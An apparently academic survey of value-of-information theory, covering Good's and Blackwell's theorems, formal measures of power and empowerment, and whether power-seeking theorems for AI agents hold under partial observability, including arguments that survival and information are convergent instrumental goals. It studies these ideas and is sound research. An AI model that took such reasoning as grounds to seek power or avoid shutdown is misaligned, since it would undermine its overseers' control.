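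Pettigrew credits Hosiasson with a more general result than Good's, that finer evidence is always worth at least as much as coarser evidence. Torsell's closer reconstruction supports a narrower reading, because Hosiasson's proof concerns repeated bets on one kind of event and relies on assumptions about frequencies that Good's does not use. The central inequality is the same in both proofs. Leonard Savage then proved a form of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), within the decision theory that Good later used.

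### Which of two sources is more informative?

Good's theorem compares a signal with no signal. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of signals is better than another whatever the agent wants. In 1951 he adopted a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. One source is more informative than a second if, whatever acts are available, the agent can use the first to attain every combination of expected losses across the states that the second allows.

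Blackwell's theorem connects this definition with noise. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets it out, three conditions on sources $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are equivalent:

- Someone who sees only the signals from $\sigma$ can reproduce $\sigma'$ by adding random noise. Statisticians call $\sigma'$ a garbling of $\sigma$.
- Every strategy that is achievable with $\sigma'$ is achievable with $\sigma$.
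- Every Bayesian agent, with any prior and any goal, values $\sigma$ at least as highly as $\sigma'$.

For example, an agent with 85 per cent hearing can imitate 65 per cent hearing by randomly reversing what it hears two times in seven. It would never gain by doing this, but having the option means it can't be worse off than an agent with the poorer hearing. This proves the easy direction of the theorem. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the converse geometrically. The strategies achievable with $\sigma$ form a convex set. If $\sigma'$ is not a garbling of $\sigma$, some strategy based on $\sigma'$ lies outside that set, and a flat surface separates the two. The surface has one coefficient for each pair of state and act. If these coefficients are used as the payoffs in a decision problem, an agent does strictly better with $\sigma'$ than with $\sigma$.

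Sherman and Stein proved the link between the definition and garbling for sources with finitely many signals. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof without this restriction. Good's theorem is the special case in which $\sigma'$ always gives the same signal, since anyone can imitate such a source.

In terms of beliefs, a more informative source spreads the agent's later beliefs further apart without changing their average. An agent that starts at even odds moves to 0.15 or 0.85 with good hearing, but only to 0.35 or 0.65 with poor hearing. Gans applies this to prediction systems whose users have different or changing goals. He argues that developers should usually train such a system to give accurate probabilities and let users apply their own preferences afterwards. Under his assumptions, building one set of preferences into the training pushes the system's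 beliefs closer together, and no later adjustment can recover the lost information.

For many pairs of sources, neither is a garbling of the other. Suppose the agent in the one-shot problem can have either one growl or a brief look through a crack, which shows the tiger 30 per cent of the time and otherwise shows nothing. The look is not a garbling of the growl, because it sometimes makes the agent certain where the tiger is, and a growl with added noise never does. The growl is not a garbling of the look either, because an agent that has only the look, and guesses when it sees nothing, names the right side 65 per cent of the time, which is less often than with a growl.

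An agent that loses 100 to the tiger values the growl at 0 and the look at $0.3\times10=3$. If the agent has armour and loses only 10 to the tiger, it can open a door after a single growl and expect $0.85\times10-0.15\times10=7$, while the look is still worth 3. The two agents have the same beliefs and the same acts but rank the sources in opposite ways. By Blackwell's theorem, if one source were at least as valuable as the other for every goal, the other would be a garbling of it. So whenever neither source is a garbling of the other, agents with different goals can rank them in opposite ways.

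The source that leaves less uncertainty is not always the more useful one. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that a source that is more informative in Blackwell's sense lowers expected uncertainty by every concave measure, including entropy. But entropy also ranks pairs of sources that Blackwell's order does not. It ranks the growl above the look, because the growl leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty on average and the look leaves 0.70, but the agent without armour has no use for the growl.

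Sources can also be accurate about different things. *New Sufficient Conditions for Lower Bounding the Optimal Policy of a POMDP* (Krishnamurthy, 2018) considers states arranged in a row and two sensors, one more accurate in the middle of the row and the other at the ends. Blackwell's order does not rank these sensors, but Lehmann precision, a less demanding criterion, can rank such sensors when the states and signals are suitably ordered. Krishnamurthy also notes that noise counts as garbling only if it comes after the sensor. If something scrambles the state before a sensor reads it, the reading is noisier in the everyday sense, but Blackwell's order may not rank it below a direct reading.

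*Weighted Garbling* (2024) develops another order for ranking information sources, for agents that can use the same source many times before they decide, in a world that keeps changing. When there are only two states, the better source is the one that can produce more extreme beliefs, so the crack is better than the growl. If the tiger keeps changing doors, old growls soon stop being useful for locating it, but an agent that keeps looking through the crack will eventually see the tiger and can act at once.

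### Reading possible value off a diagram

Sometimes an analyst knows which variables affect which others but has no probabilities or payoffs. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to tell from a causal influence diagram alone whether an observation could have positive value. The diagram has nodes for chance variables, the agent's decision and the agent's utility, with arrows for causal influence. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent sees that variable before choosing.

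To test a variable $X$ that the decision does not affect:

1. Draw an arrow from $X$ to the decision, if there isn't one already.
2. Find every path that links $X$ to a utility node downstream of the decision, ignoring the direction of the arrows.
3. Check whether the decision and the agent's other observations block each path. A variable in that group blocks a path that runs through it, unless two arrows of the path meet there. Where two arrows do meet, the node blocks the path unless that node or something downstream of it is in the group.

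If every path is blocked, $X$ is worthless to the agent for any probabilities and payoffs. If a path is open, some choice of probabilities and payoffs gives $X$ positive value. Earlier researchers proved the first claim, and Everitt and colleagues give what they describe as the first correct proof of the second.

In their example, a university uses a system to predict applicants' grades. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects her education, and her education affects her grade. Knowing the high school can therefore improve the prediction. Gender affects none of these, so knowing it can't help. By the same test, learning a student's race adds nothing once the system sees the school, because the school blocks the only path from race to the grade. If the university hid the school from the system, that path would open and knowing race could improve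 the prediction.

In the tiger problem, the tiger's position affects both the growl and the payoff, so a path runs from the growl through the position to the payoff. This path stays open as long as the agent can't see the tiger. Suppose the agent is also unsure how good its hearing is. Position and hearing quality then both have arrows into the growl. A hearing test is useless to an agent that hears no growl, but it might help one that hears a growl, because the agent can use the result to judge how far to trust what it heard.

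One free growl passes the diagram test but is worth 0 with the payoffs used here, because the test shows only that a variable could have value. The original result also covers only a single decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends it to problems with several decisions, if the agent can work out its best choices one at a time, starting from the last.

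### Signals that the agent must pay for

Good's theorem doesn't imply that the agent should listen when each growl subtracts 1 from its reward. It should listen only if the information is worth more than the reward it gives up. Listening once would lose it 1. Listening twice subtracts 2, but the information is worth 4.975, for a net gain of 2.975. The three-move problem's value is slightly lower, at +2.7, because that agent couldn't leave and so spent its last move listening again, for −1, in the 25.5 per cent of cases where the growls disagreed.

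A planner that evaluates signals one at a time would never buy the first growl and would miss the gain from two. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, note that many researchers choose observations greedily in this way, though the method has no performance guarantee in general. They also distinguish committing to a set of observations in advance from letting each choice depend on earlier results. If the agent commits to three growls, it nets 2.80, less than it nets from two. If it buys a third growl only when the first two agree, it nets 3.06, because after a disagreement the third growl couldn't change its decision.

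Choosing which observations to make can be harder than using them. Krause and Guestrin give efficient algorithms for variables linked in a chain, such as readings from one sensor over time. For somewhat richer networks, they prove that choosing the best set of observations is $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete, the class that also contains the problem of finding small POMDP policies. Even calculating the value of a given set can be intractable. The downside of an observation may also depend on the hidden state, as when a medical test is riskier for patients with one illness than another.

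Convexity helps with some of these choices. In problems where the agent only picks a sensor and can't influence the state, Krishnamurthy notes that a sensor higher in Blackwell's order always gives at least as much expected future value. If it also has the best immediate reward, the agent should use it without planning further. Otherwise the agent has to weigh better information against a lower immediate reward.

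Convexity also affects when to stop gathering information. In his earlier paper on sensing, Krishnamurthy shows that if stopping is best at two beliefs, it is best at every belief between them. The value of stopping is a straight line between the two, and a convex optimal value can't rise above that line. One application is a monitor that watches for a sudden change, with a penalty for a false alarm and another for each moment of delay after the change. Its best policy is to keep watching until the probability that the change has occurred reaches a single threshold, and then raise the alarm.

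## Does information raise an agent's power for every goal?

Good's theorem shows that, for any single goal, free information never lowers the expected value an agent can achieve. Power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, so information's effect on power also depends on how many goals benefit and by how much. Researchers have proposed several formal measures of power, which sometimes give different results for what information adds.

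We can compare them on a small example. An agent faces two levers and may pull one of them, once. One lever leads to outcome $x$ and the other to outcome $y$, and the outcome is permanent. A fair coin toss decided which lever does which, and the agent didn't see the result. We don't know what the agent wants, so suppose that its utilities $u(x)$ and $u(y)$ are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

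An agent that knows nothing about the wiring gets each outcome half the time, whichever lever it pulls. Its expected utility is the mean of $u(x)$ and $u(y)$, which averages 1/2 over all goals. An agent that knows the wiring gets the outcome it prefers, and the higher of two such random numbers averages 2/3. Now suppose a free signal indicates the correct wiring with probability $q$, where $q$ is at least 1/2. The agent follows the signal, so it gets its preferred outcome with probability $q$ and otherwise gets the worse one, which averages 1/3. Over all goals, the average is

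$$\tfrac23 q+\tfrac13(1-q)=\frac{1+q}{3}.$$

For any single goal, the signal adds $(q-\tfrac12)\,|u(x)-u(y)|$, so if $q$ is above 1/2, an agent gains whenever its goal assigns $x$ and $y$ different utilities. With full knowledge of the wiring ($q=1$), an agent with utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gains 0.4, and an agent with utilities of 0.5 and 0.4 gains 0.05. An agent indifferent between $x$ and $y$ gains nothing, but exact ties have probability zero here.

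### POWER over beliefs

For a state $s$ and discount factor $\gamma$, Turner and colleagues define their average over reward functions $R$ as

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big].$$

The formula subtracts the current reward because the agent receives it just for being in $s$ and has no control over it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Without it, the result would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

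If we treat utility as the reward for each step the agent spends in an outcome, the factor cancels the discounting exactly. POWER in the two-lever problem is then 1/2 without information and 2/3 with it, whatever the discount factor. Turner and colleagues find the same values in a fully observed world. A state the agent can never leave has POWER 1/2, and a state where it can either stay forever or move permanently to one other state has POWER 2/3. So by this measure, an agent that doesn't know which of its two levers leads to which outcome has no more power than an agent with no choice.

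Turner and colleagues define POWER only for states that the agent can see. To extend it to a belief $b$, we can replace the optimal value of the state with that of the belief, and the current reward with its average:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(b)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\Big[V^*_R(b)-\sum_s b(s)R(s)\Big].$$

For each goal, optimal value is convex in the belief and the average current reward is linear, so their difference is convex. An average of convex functions is convex too, and the factor in front is positive. POWER is therefore a convex function of the belief, and by Jensen's inequality a free signal cannot lower it on average:

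$$\sum_o\Pr(o)\,\mathrm{POWER}(b^o)\;\ge\;\mathrm{POWER}(b).$$

The agent's expected gain in POWER from the signal equals the value of the information, averaged over goals and multiplied by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. The current reward cancels out because the beliefs after the signal average to the belief before it. The signal therefore raises expected POWER if it is useful for a set of goals with positive probability, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

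The derivation compares agents that have different goals but the same belief, so it assumes that their rewards give them no extra evidence about the hidden state. It also holds the distribution of goals fixed, and the result depends on that distribution. Turner and colleagues point out that if every goal in the distribution is to reach a certain dead end, that dead end has the highest POWER. Similarly, if every goal assigns equal value to $x$ and $y$, knowing the wiring adds no POWER.

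### Attainable lotteries

Tarsney measures power by comparing the sets of lotteries that agents can attain. Without information, an agent in the two-lever problem can attain only one lottery, with even odds of $x$ and $y$. Choosing a lever at random doesn't change these odds. With a signal of accuracy $q$, the agent can give $x$ any probability from $1-q$ to $q$ by following the signal, doing the opposite, or mixing the two. If it knows the wiring, it can give $x$ any probability.

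On Tarsney's simplest definition, one situation gives an agent at least as much power as another if the agent can attain every lottery it could attain from the other, and strictly more if it can also attain other lotteries. He then asks what a "random agent" would choose. This agent maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome over another, rules out no utility function, and gives probability zero to valuing all outcomes equally. If two situations have equal expected utility, the agent chooses between them at random.

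His Proposition 1 states that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the situation with the larger set, and strictly more likely if the set is strictly larger. The proof uses the same geometry as Blackwell's theorem. For any lottery that only the larger set contains, some utility function assigns it a higher value than everything in the smaller set. All utility functions sufficiently close to that one do the same, and together they have positive probability. No utility function makes the smaller set better, because the larger set contains everything in it. The remaining agents are indifferent and split evenly between the two situations.

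Tarsney shows that information fits this definition. An agent that declines free information picks one of its available actions. An agent that accepts it will face the same actions again after each possible signal. If it plans to take the same action whatever it learns, it gets the same overall lottery as it would have by taking that action without the information. Free information therefore never shrinks the set of lotteries the agent can attain. Tarsney concludes that information is a convergent instrumental goal, and he counts cognitive improvements that let an agent learn more from its existing evidence as a way of acquiring information.

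By the argument in the proof, free information strictly enlarges the set of attainable lotteries exactly when it has positive value for at least one possible goal, which need not be the agent's own. In the one-shot tiger problem, one free growl makes a new lottery attainable, with an 85 per cent chance of the reward and a 15 per cent chance of the tiger. Only the agent in armour would choose this lottery over leaving, but the growl also raises the power, in Tarsney's sense, of the agent without armour.

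Proposition 2 guarantees a gain for every agent that isn't indifferent among all outcomes, under a stricter condition. The smaller set must lie in the interior of the larger one, so that the larger set extends beyond it in every direction. An agent can then improve on its favorite lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The two levers meet this condition only if $x$ and $y$ are the only outcomes. Tarsney assumes at least three, and an agent that cared only about some third outcome $z$, which neither lever can produce, would gain nothing. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the only outcomes, three levers that lead to them in an unknown order meet the condition. An uninformed agent can attain only equal odds of all three, while an informed one can attain any lottery over them.

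A looser definition lets us relabel the outcomes before comparing sets. This helps compare situations that lead to different outcomes, such as a pair of levers the agent understands and an unfamiliar pair with other results. By Proposition 3, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the situation with more power in this sense, but not always more likely. In Tarsney's counterexample, one option is a fixed lottery that gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other is a choice between a lottery with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns the fixed lottery into one of the pair, so the pair confers more power. But agents that prefer the first outcome to the second take the fixed lottery, and those with the opposite preference take the pair. Since the two preferences are equally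 likely, a random agent is equally likely to choose either option.

### Empowerment

A third measure comes from research on animals and robots that have no explicit task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, measure how much an agent can do and also perceive itself doing. They call this quantity empowerment. If $A$ is the agent's action, or a sequence of them, and $O$ is what it later observes, empowerment is

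$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;O).$$

Here $I(A;O)$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that the observation reveals on average about which action the agent took. The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, not what it will do. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a communication channel. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, present it as a measure of preparedness, such as the advantage of owning a corkscrew even when you have no bottle to open. If each action has a certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results the agent can reach.

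Suppose the agent can see whether it got $x$ or $y$. If it doesn't know the wiring, both outcomes are equally likely after either lever, so the lever can't be inferred from the outcome and the agent's empowerment is 0 bits. If it knows the wiring, the lever can be inferred and empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues make the general point that empowerment can vanish when the agent can't tell apart states in which its actions work differently.

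| What the agent knows | POWER | Attainable probabilities of $x$ | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the wiring | 0.5 | 0.5 only | 0 bits |
| A signal that is right 85 per cent of the time | 0.617 | 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.39 bits |
| The wiring | 0.667 | 0 to 1 | 1 bit |

Information provably never lowers empowerment on average. Klyubin and colleagues note that observing the context before acting can't reduce average empowerment, because the agent could always ignore what it saw. Tarsney applies the same reasoning to lotteries. Salge and colleagues report a second proof, which uses Jensen's inequality. They place the empowerment of an agent that sees part of the state between that of an agent that sees none of it and one that sees all of it.

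*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent believes they have. Given the actual wiring, the levers have an objective empowerment of 1 bit before the agent learns anything, and learning raises only the subjective figure. An agent that is sure of the wrong wiring has 1 bit of both, although it always gets the outcome it likes less. Its utility averages 1/3, which is less than it would get by pulling a lever at random.

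Empowerment also depends on what the agent sees after it acts. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) points out that an agent's control over its observations can grow either because it can bring about more states of the world or because its senses can tell more of them apart. If an agent that knows the wiring can no longer observe whether it got $x$ or $y$, its empowerment drops from 1 bit to 0, but its POWER stays at 2/3 because it still gets the outcome it wants.

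### Bad news, useless news and expensive news

These results don't imply that every piece of news raises power. Suppose the agent knows the wiring, but there is an even chance that the mechanism has jammed, so that $x$ happens whichever lever the agent pulls. Agents that prefer $x$ always get it, so their utility averages 2/3. Agents that prefer $y$ pull the lever for $y$ and succeed half the time, so their utility averages 1/2. POWER is the mean of the two, 7/12, or about 0.583.

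If the agent then learns that the levers have jammed, its POWER falls to 1/2, and if it learns that they work, its POWER rises to 2/3. The average is still 7/12, and the agent would pull the same lever in any case, so it has no reason to seek or avoid the news. The attainable lotteries don't change, since $y$ can have any probability from 0 to 1/2 with or without the news.

Yet the news does raise average empowerment. Before it arrives, an $x$ could come from pulling the lever for $x$ or from a jam, which limits the capacity to 0.32 bits. Afterwards, the capacity is 1 bit if the levers work and 0 if they don't, for an average of 0.5. The agent can now tell more from the outcome about which lever it pulled, but the news doesn't help it get what it wants.

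Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, find a similar gap in their study of AI assistants that try to increase a person's power. They compare empowerment with a measure based on the person's probability of attaining each of a set of possible goals. They prove that a high score on the goal-based measure guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but not the reverse. An assistant that maximises empowerment may therefore choose an interface that gives the person broad influence over irrelevant details, even when another interface would let them attain every goal they might have. In simulated random environments, the two measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. This is a good reason not to treat extra bits as extra power in the ordinary sense.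 Turner and colleagues likewise argue that POWER gives intuitive answers in some cases where empowerment doesn't.

Information can leave an agent worse off by any of these standards if acquiring it reduces the agent's utility. Suppose learning the wiring reduces utility by $c$. Before subtracting $c$, the information raises expected utility by half the difference between $u(x)$ and $u(y)$, so only agents with a difference greater than $2c$ should acquire it. With uniform utilities, the proportion of such agents is $(1-2c)^2$, which is 64 per cent when $c = 0.1$ and 36 per cent when $c = 0.2$. If every agent had to learn the wiring when $c = 0.2$, average utility would fall from 0.5 to about 0.467, though more than a third of the agents would still gain.

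### Is the result true by definition?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow doubts that claims of this kind establish much. He considers a definition of power as the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs. Power is then bound to be useful, because the definition excludes anything that could make it harmful. He compares it to having birthday candles, or being able to dance the Macarena, at no cost. Neither could harm an agent, but we shouldn't conclude from this that superintelligent machines will pursue either one.

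Tarsney quotes this objection and notes that Gallow's definition refers to the agent's own ends, while the set of attainable lotteries doesn't depend on what the agent wants. The comparison still applies to Proposition 1. A free candle makes attainable some new lotteries in which the candle burns, so under the proposition, having the candle ranks above not having it.

Tarsney replies, first, that the results also apply when gaining power involves some loss or risk, since an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful situation will accept some of either to get there. For instance, an agent that values $x$ at 1 and $y$ at 0 should accept up to a 50 per cent risk of an outcome worth 0 to learn the wiring. Second, he argues that such simple notions of power cover more specific goals on the usual lists, including survival as well as information. A dead agent is left with a single lottery, which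 it could roughly have obtained by staying alive and doing nothing.

His point about what agents would give up distinguishes information from candles better than Proposition 1 does. Only an agent that cares about candles would give up anything for one, but every agent that ranks $x$ and $y$ differently would give up something to learn the wiring, though at most half the difference in value between them. This limit matters because Thorstad argues that a case for catastrophic risk has to show how far agents would go for power, not just that they would pursue some.

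Gallow also questions whether the same outcomes are available with and without the information. In what he calls a grand-world decision, the description of an outcome includes how the agent brought it about, and an agent may care about that, for example because it enjoys being surprised. Getting $x$ knowingly and getting $x$ by luck are then different outcomes, so the uninformed lottery is no longer in the informed agent's set of options. Suppose we give the four combinations of outcome and knowledge independent uniform utilities. An agent that doesn't look at the wiring gets the mean of two of these utilities, and one that looks gets the higher of the other two. Looking is better with probability 17/24, or about 71 per cent. Information is therefore still useful for most goals, as Tarsney's looser definition would lead us to expect, but not for all.

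Gallow's theorems show that agents with random desires lean towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow suspects that cognitive enhancement leaves more to chance, because the agent can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. Whether learning leaves more to chance depends again on what counts as an outcome. An agent that is about to learn the wiring can't predict which lever it will pull, but it can be certain of getting $x$ if it wants $x$.

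Tarsney concedes that real options will rarely have one attainable set inside the other, because information is hardly ever free and most choices give up some lotteries to gain others. He regards his results as useful idealisations, like Good's theorem. Apart from Proposition 2, they don't show how much more likely a random agent is to choose power, because that depends on the distribution of goals. He also sets aside agents that are averse to seeking power as such.

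He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict, for every two situations, which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His counterexample has three outcomes, and we can restate it as a choice between two signals about three levers labelled $x$, $y$ and $z$. With the first signal, the agent learns that every label is wrong, so pulling the lever marked $x$ gives even odds of $y$ and $z$. With the second, it learns that the labels are all correct with probability 0.6 and otherwise all wrong, so the lever marked $x$ gives $x$ with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 does better with the first signal, expecting 1 rather than 0.8. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 does better with the second, expecting 0.6 rather than 0.5.

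How POWER ranks the two signals depends on the distribution of goals. With independent uniform utilities, POWER is 0.625 for the signal that every label is wrong and 0.6 for the other. If most agents cared about just one outcome, the order would reverse.

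## What the power-seeking theorems prove without full observability

POWER and attainable lotteries measure what an agent could achieve. Turner and colleagues also proved theorems about what optimal agents tend to do. In a finite, fully observed MDP with suitable symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to take the action that keeps more options open. These theorems are relevant to gathering information only if some version of them holds when part of the world is hidden.

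### The permutation argument

A stripped-down version of the video game Pac-Man shows how the proof works. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use it as their opening example. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose that only the final outcome matters and that the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

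| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases, and the particular numbers hardly matter. If a utility function makes death by the ghost strictly best, swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's makes the cherry strictly best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple strictly best. Both new functions favour going right. No two of these swaps produce the same function, so among the permutations of any utility function, at least twice as many strictly favour right as strictly favour left.

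The same argument works in larger worlds if the futures available after one action contain a copy of those available after the other, meaning that some swap of states turns every future on the smaller side into one on the larger side. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, when this holds, at least as many permutations favour the larger side as the smaller. They asked whether several copies would guarantee a larger majority, and Turner and Tadepalli proved that $n$ suitable copies give a ratio of at least $n$ to 1.

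"Most" here refers to a count of permutations, which gives a probability only if all permutations are equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. For example, nobody designing a Pac-Man player would choose the first two rows of the table.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges that "most real-world tasks are partially observable", though Alexander Turner, the lead author, and his coauthors expect their main conclusions to generalise. In a 2020 post, *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, Turner reported extending the results to worlds with chance events and to worlds where the next step depends on several recent states. The results still assumed that the world was "finite and fully observable".

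### Why the belief process does not inherit the theorem

A POMDP's belief process is a fully observed MDP, but one obstacle to applying the theorem to it is that the theorem assumes finitely many states, while beliefs form a continuum. Limiting the number of steps removes this obstacle, because the process can then reach only finitely many beliefs.

The rewards cause more trouble, because they have to be linear in the belief. If being certain of the cherry is worth 10 and being certain of the apple is worth 0, then even odds must be worth 5. The permutation argument would swap the values of even odds and certainty of the cherry, making even odds worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. No rewards for the fruits themselves could produce these values, because they describe an agent that prefers being unsure to being certain of either fruit.

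We can't ignore this restriction and just count beliefs. Suppose Pac-Man still meets the ghost on the left, but on the right he finds three closed boxes. Each contains either a cherry or an apple, and the probabilities of a cherry are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. He takes one box and never sees inside it. He can end up with three different beliefs on the right and only one on the left, so if we could choose each belief's reward freely, at least three quarters of the permutations would favour going right.

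But suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 7 and 0. If the ghost is worth 10, Pac-Man goes left. If the ghost is worth 7, the best box has an expected value of only $0.6\times10=6$, so he still goes left. He goes right only if the ghost is worth 0. Left is therefore best in four of the six permutations of these values, even though it leads to fewer beliefs.

### Lotteries over what the agent sees

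In 2021 Turner resolved both difficulties by realising that the theorems don't require an MDP. They require an agent that chooses from a finite set of lotteries over outcomes, gives each outcome a utility and maximises expected utility. If the outcome is the whole sequence of observations the agent will receive, then each policy corresponds to one lottery over such sequences, whether or not the agent sees the state. With finitely many actions, observations and steps, there are finitely many lotteries. Utilities can also be permuted freely among the sequences, because no sequence is a mixture of others.

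Without full observability, the theorems apply to agents whose goals are about what they observe rather than the state of the world. Two policies that produce identical observations have the same value to such an agent, even if they leave the hidden part of the world in different conditions. The theorems therefore don't cover a treasure hunter who wants the treasure to be safe after he has left, since he cares about something he won't observe.

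Turner's main example is an agent that watches a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels for 50 steps. At each step it flips one pixel. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and none of its later actions affect the image. It then has only one possible future. If it flips the second pixel instead, it keeps its control for the remaining 49 steps and can produce

$$(100\times100)^{49}=10^{196}$$

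different sequences of images. Swapping the sequence that follows death with each of these in turn gives $10^{196}$ copies. So for every utility function over observation histories, at least $10^{196}/(10^{196}+1)$ of its permutations rank flipping the second pixel at least as high as flipping the first.

The tendency also applies when both actions leave the agent alive. If the first action let the agent flip only two of the pixels, the agent could still produce $2^{49}$ sequences, or about $5.6\times10^{14}$, but the other action would allow roughly $10^{181}$ times as many.

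How strong the tendency is depends on what the agent's utility is allowed to depend on. Turner compares three cases, which are easiest to see with an image of only four pixels:

| What utility depends on | Futures after dying | Futures after surviving | Tendency to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence of observations | 1 | $4^{49}$, or about $3\times10^{29}$ | Strong |
| The final state, for an agent that maximises average reward | 1 | 16 | Moderate |
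| The sequence of actions and observations | $4^{49}$ | $4^{49}$ | None |

In the middle row, Turner concludes that at least 16 in 17 permutations favour survival. The exact figure should be 8 in 9, because every step flips exactly one pixel, so only half of the 16 possible images can appear after a fixed number of steps. This doesn't affect his point that the tendency is far weaker for rewards on states.

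In the last row, a dead agent can still press any button. The presses don't change the image, but a utility function over actions and observations can still value each sequence of presses differently. Death therefore leaves as many distinct futures as survival, and a permutation can swap the values of the futures after death with the values of those after survival, so exactly as many permutations strictly favour dying as surviving. Turner expects the best behaviour for a typical goal of this kind to look like "random twitching".

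The same fact about buttons explains Turner's remark about reversible worlds, in which the present state contains enough information to work out the past. In such a world, each sequence of actions leads to a different state. If the agent sees the whole state, it can work out every action it took from its observations. A utility function over observations then behaves like one over actions and observations, and the tendency to seek power disappears. If the agent sees only part of the state, different actions may produce the same observations, so reversibility no longer guarantees this result. Partial observability can therefore make power-seeking, in Turner's sense, more likely.

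Turner largely leaves open the case of worlds with chance events. In the pixel example, each policy leads with certainty to one sequence, and any such sequence can be swapped with any other. When events are random, a policy can lead to several sequences, and a swap works only if their probabilities match. Suppose one action turns on a light that is equally likely to be orange or purple, while another turns on a light that is equally likely to be red, green or blue. No relabelling turns a lottery with two equal chances into one with three, so the theorem doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues had already warned that irregular chance events could make the symmetry condition hard to meet.

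This gap matters for studying information-gathering. An agent that knows the rules of the pixel world can predict every image its actions will produce, so it has nothing to learn. But when an agent waits for a signal about something hidden, the signal is random from its point of view.

### An agent that sees nothing

An unpublished note applies the lottery method to a POMDP whose agent is blind, meaning it receives the same signal whatever happens. The POMDP has nine states: a start, two further states $s_1$ and $s_2$, and six terminal states in three pairs, $x_1,y_1$ to $x_3,y_3$. The agent can go left or right. The world has chance events, but because the signal never distinguishes one state from another, each action takes the agent from its current belief to exactly one new belief.

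Illustrative odds on these states show how the permutations work. Suppose each pair is a lottery that gives $x$ with probability 0.7 and $y$ with probability 0.3, and the agent cares only about the terminal state. From $s_1$ it can choose between the first two pairs, while from $s_2$ it can only get the third. Swapping $x_3$ with $x_1$ and $y_3$ with $y_1$ turns the lottery available from $s_2</sub>$ into the first one available from $s_1$, and swapping the third pair with the second turns it into the other. Because $s_1$ offers two copies of the lottery available from $s_2$, at least twice as many permutations strictly favour heading for $s_1$ as strictly favour $s_2$.

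The swaps exchange rewards between states of the world. Each belief's reward is then the average of the swapped rewards, weighted by the probabilities the belief gives to the states, so rewards stay linear in the belief. The condition is fragile. In this example, neither swap would work if the probabilities in the third pair were 0.6 and 0.4.

The note shows that the theorem can hold in at least one POMDP with the right symmetry. It doesn't cover POMDPs in general, and the agent in its example can't gather information because no action changes what the agent sees.

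### Would counting histories favour watching noise?

If having more possible observations meant having more power, an agent might be drawn to anything unpredictable, such as the static on an untuned television. We can test this with the two-lever problem, where the agent doesn't know which lever leads to $x$ and which to $y$. Before pulling a lever, the agent can look at a diagram of the wiring, watch an unrelated coin toss or look at a blank wall. After pulling it, the agent sees whether it got $x$ or $y$. Each complete history of what the agent has seen is assigned a utility drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

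| What the agent looks at | Possible histories | Attainable lotteries | Average optimal value | Share of goals better served than by the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | |
| Unrelated coin toss | 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Wiring diagram | 4 | 4 | 2/3 | 11/15 |

The coin toss doubles the number of histories but gives the agent no influence over which one occurs. Each of the four has probability 1/4 whatever the agent does. Half of the goals do better with the coin toss and half with the wall, depending only on the value they assign to the sights themselves. Turner's argument counts lotteries rather than histories, so it doesn't wrongly favour noise.

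It also gives the right answer for the diagram. Looking at the wall leads to "wall, then $x$" or "wall, then $y$", with equal probability. An agent that looks at the diagram and always goes for $x$ will see one of the two possible diagrams followed by $x$, also with equal probability. Swapping histories turns the wall's lottery into this one, and a different swap turns it into the lottery for an agent that always goes for $y$. So for any utility function over these histories, at least twice as many permutations strictly favour the diagram as strictly favour the wall. The permutation argument can therefore favour gathering information even when chance is involved, if the probabilities match.

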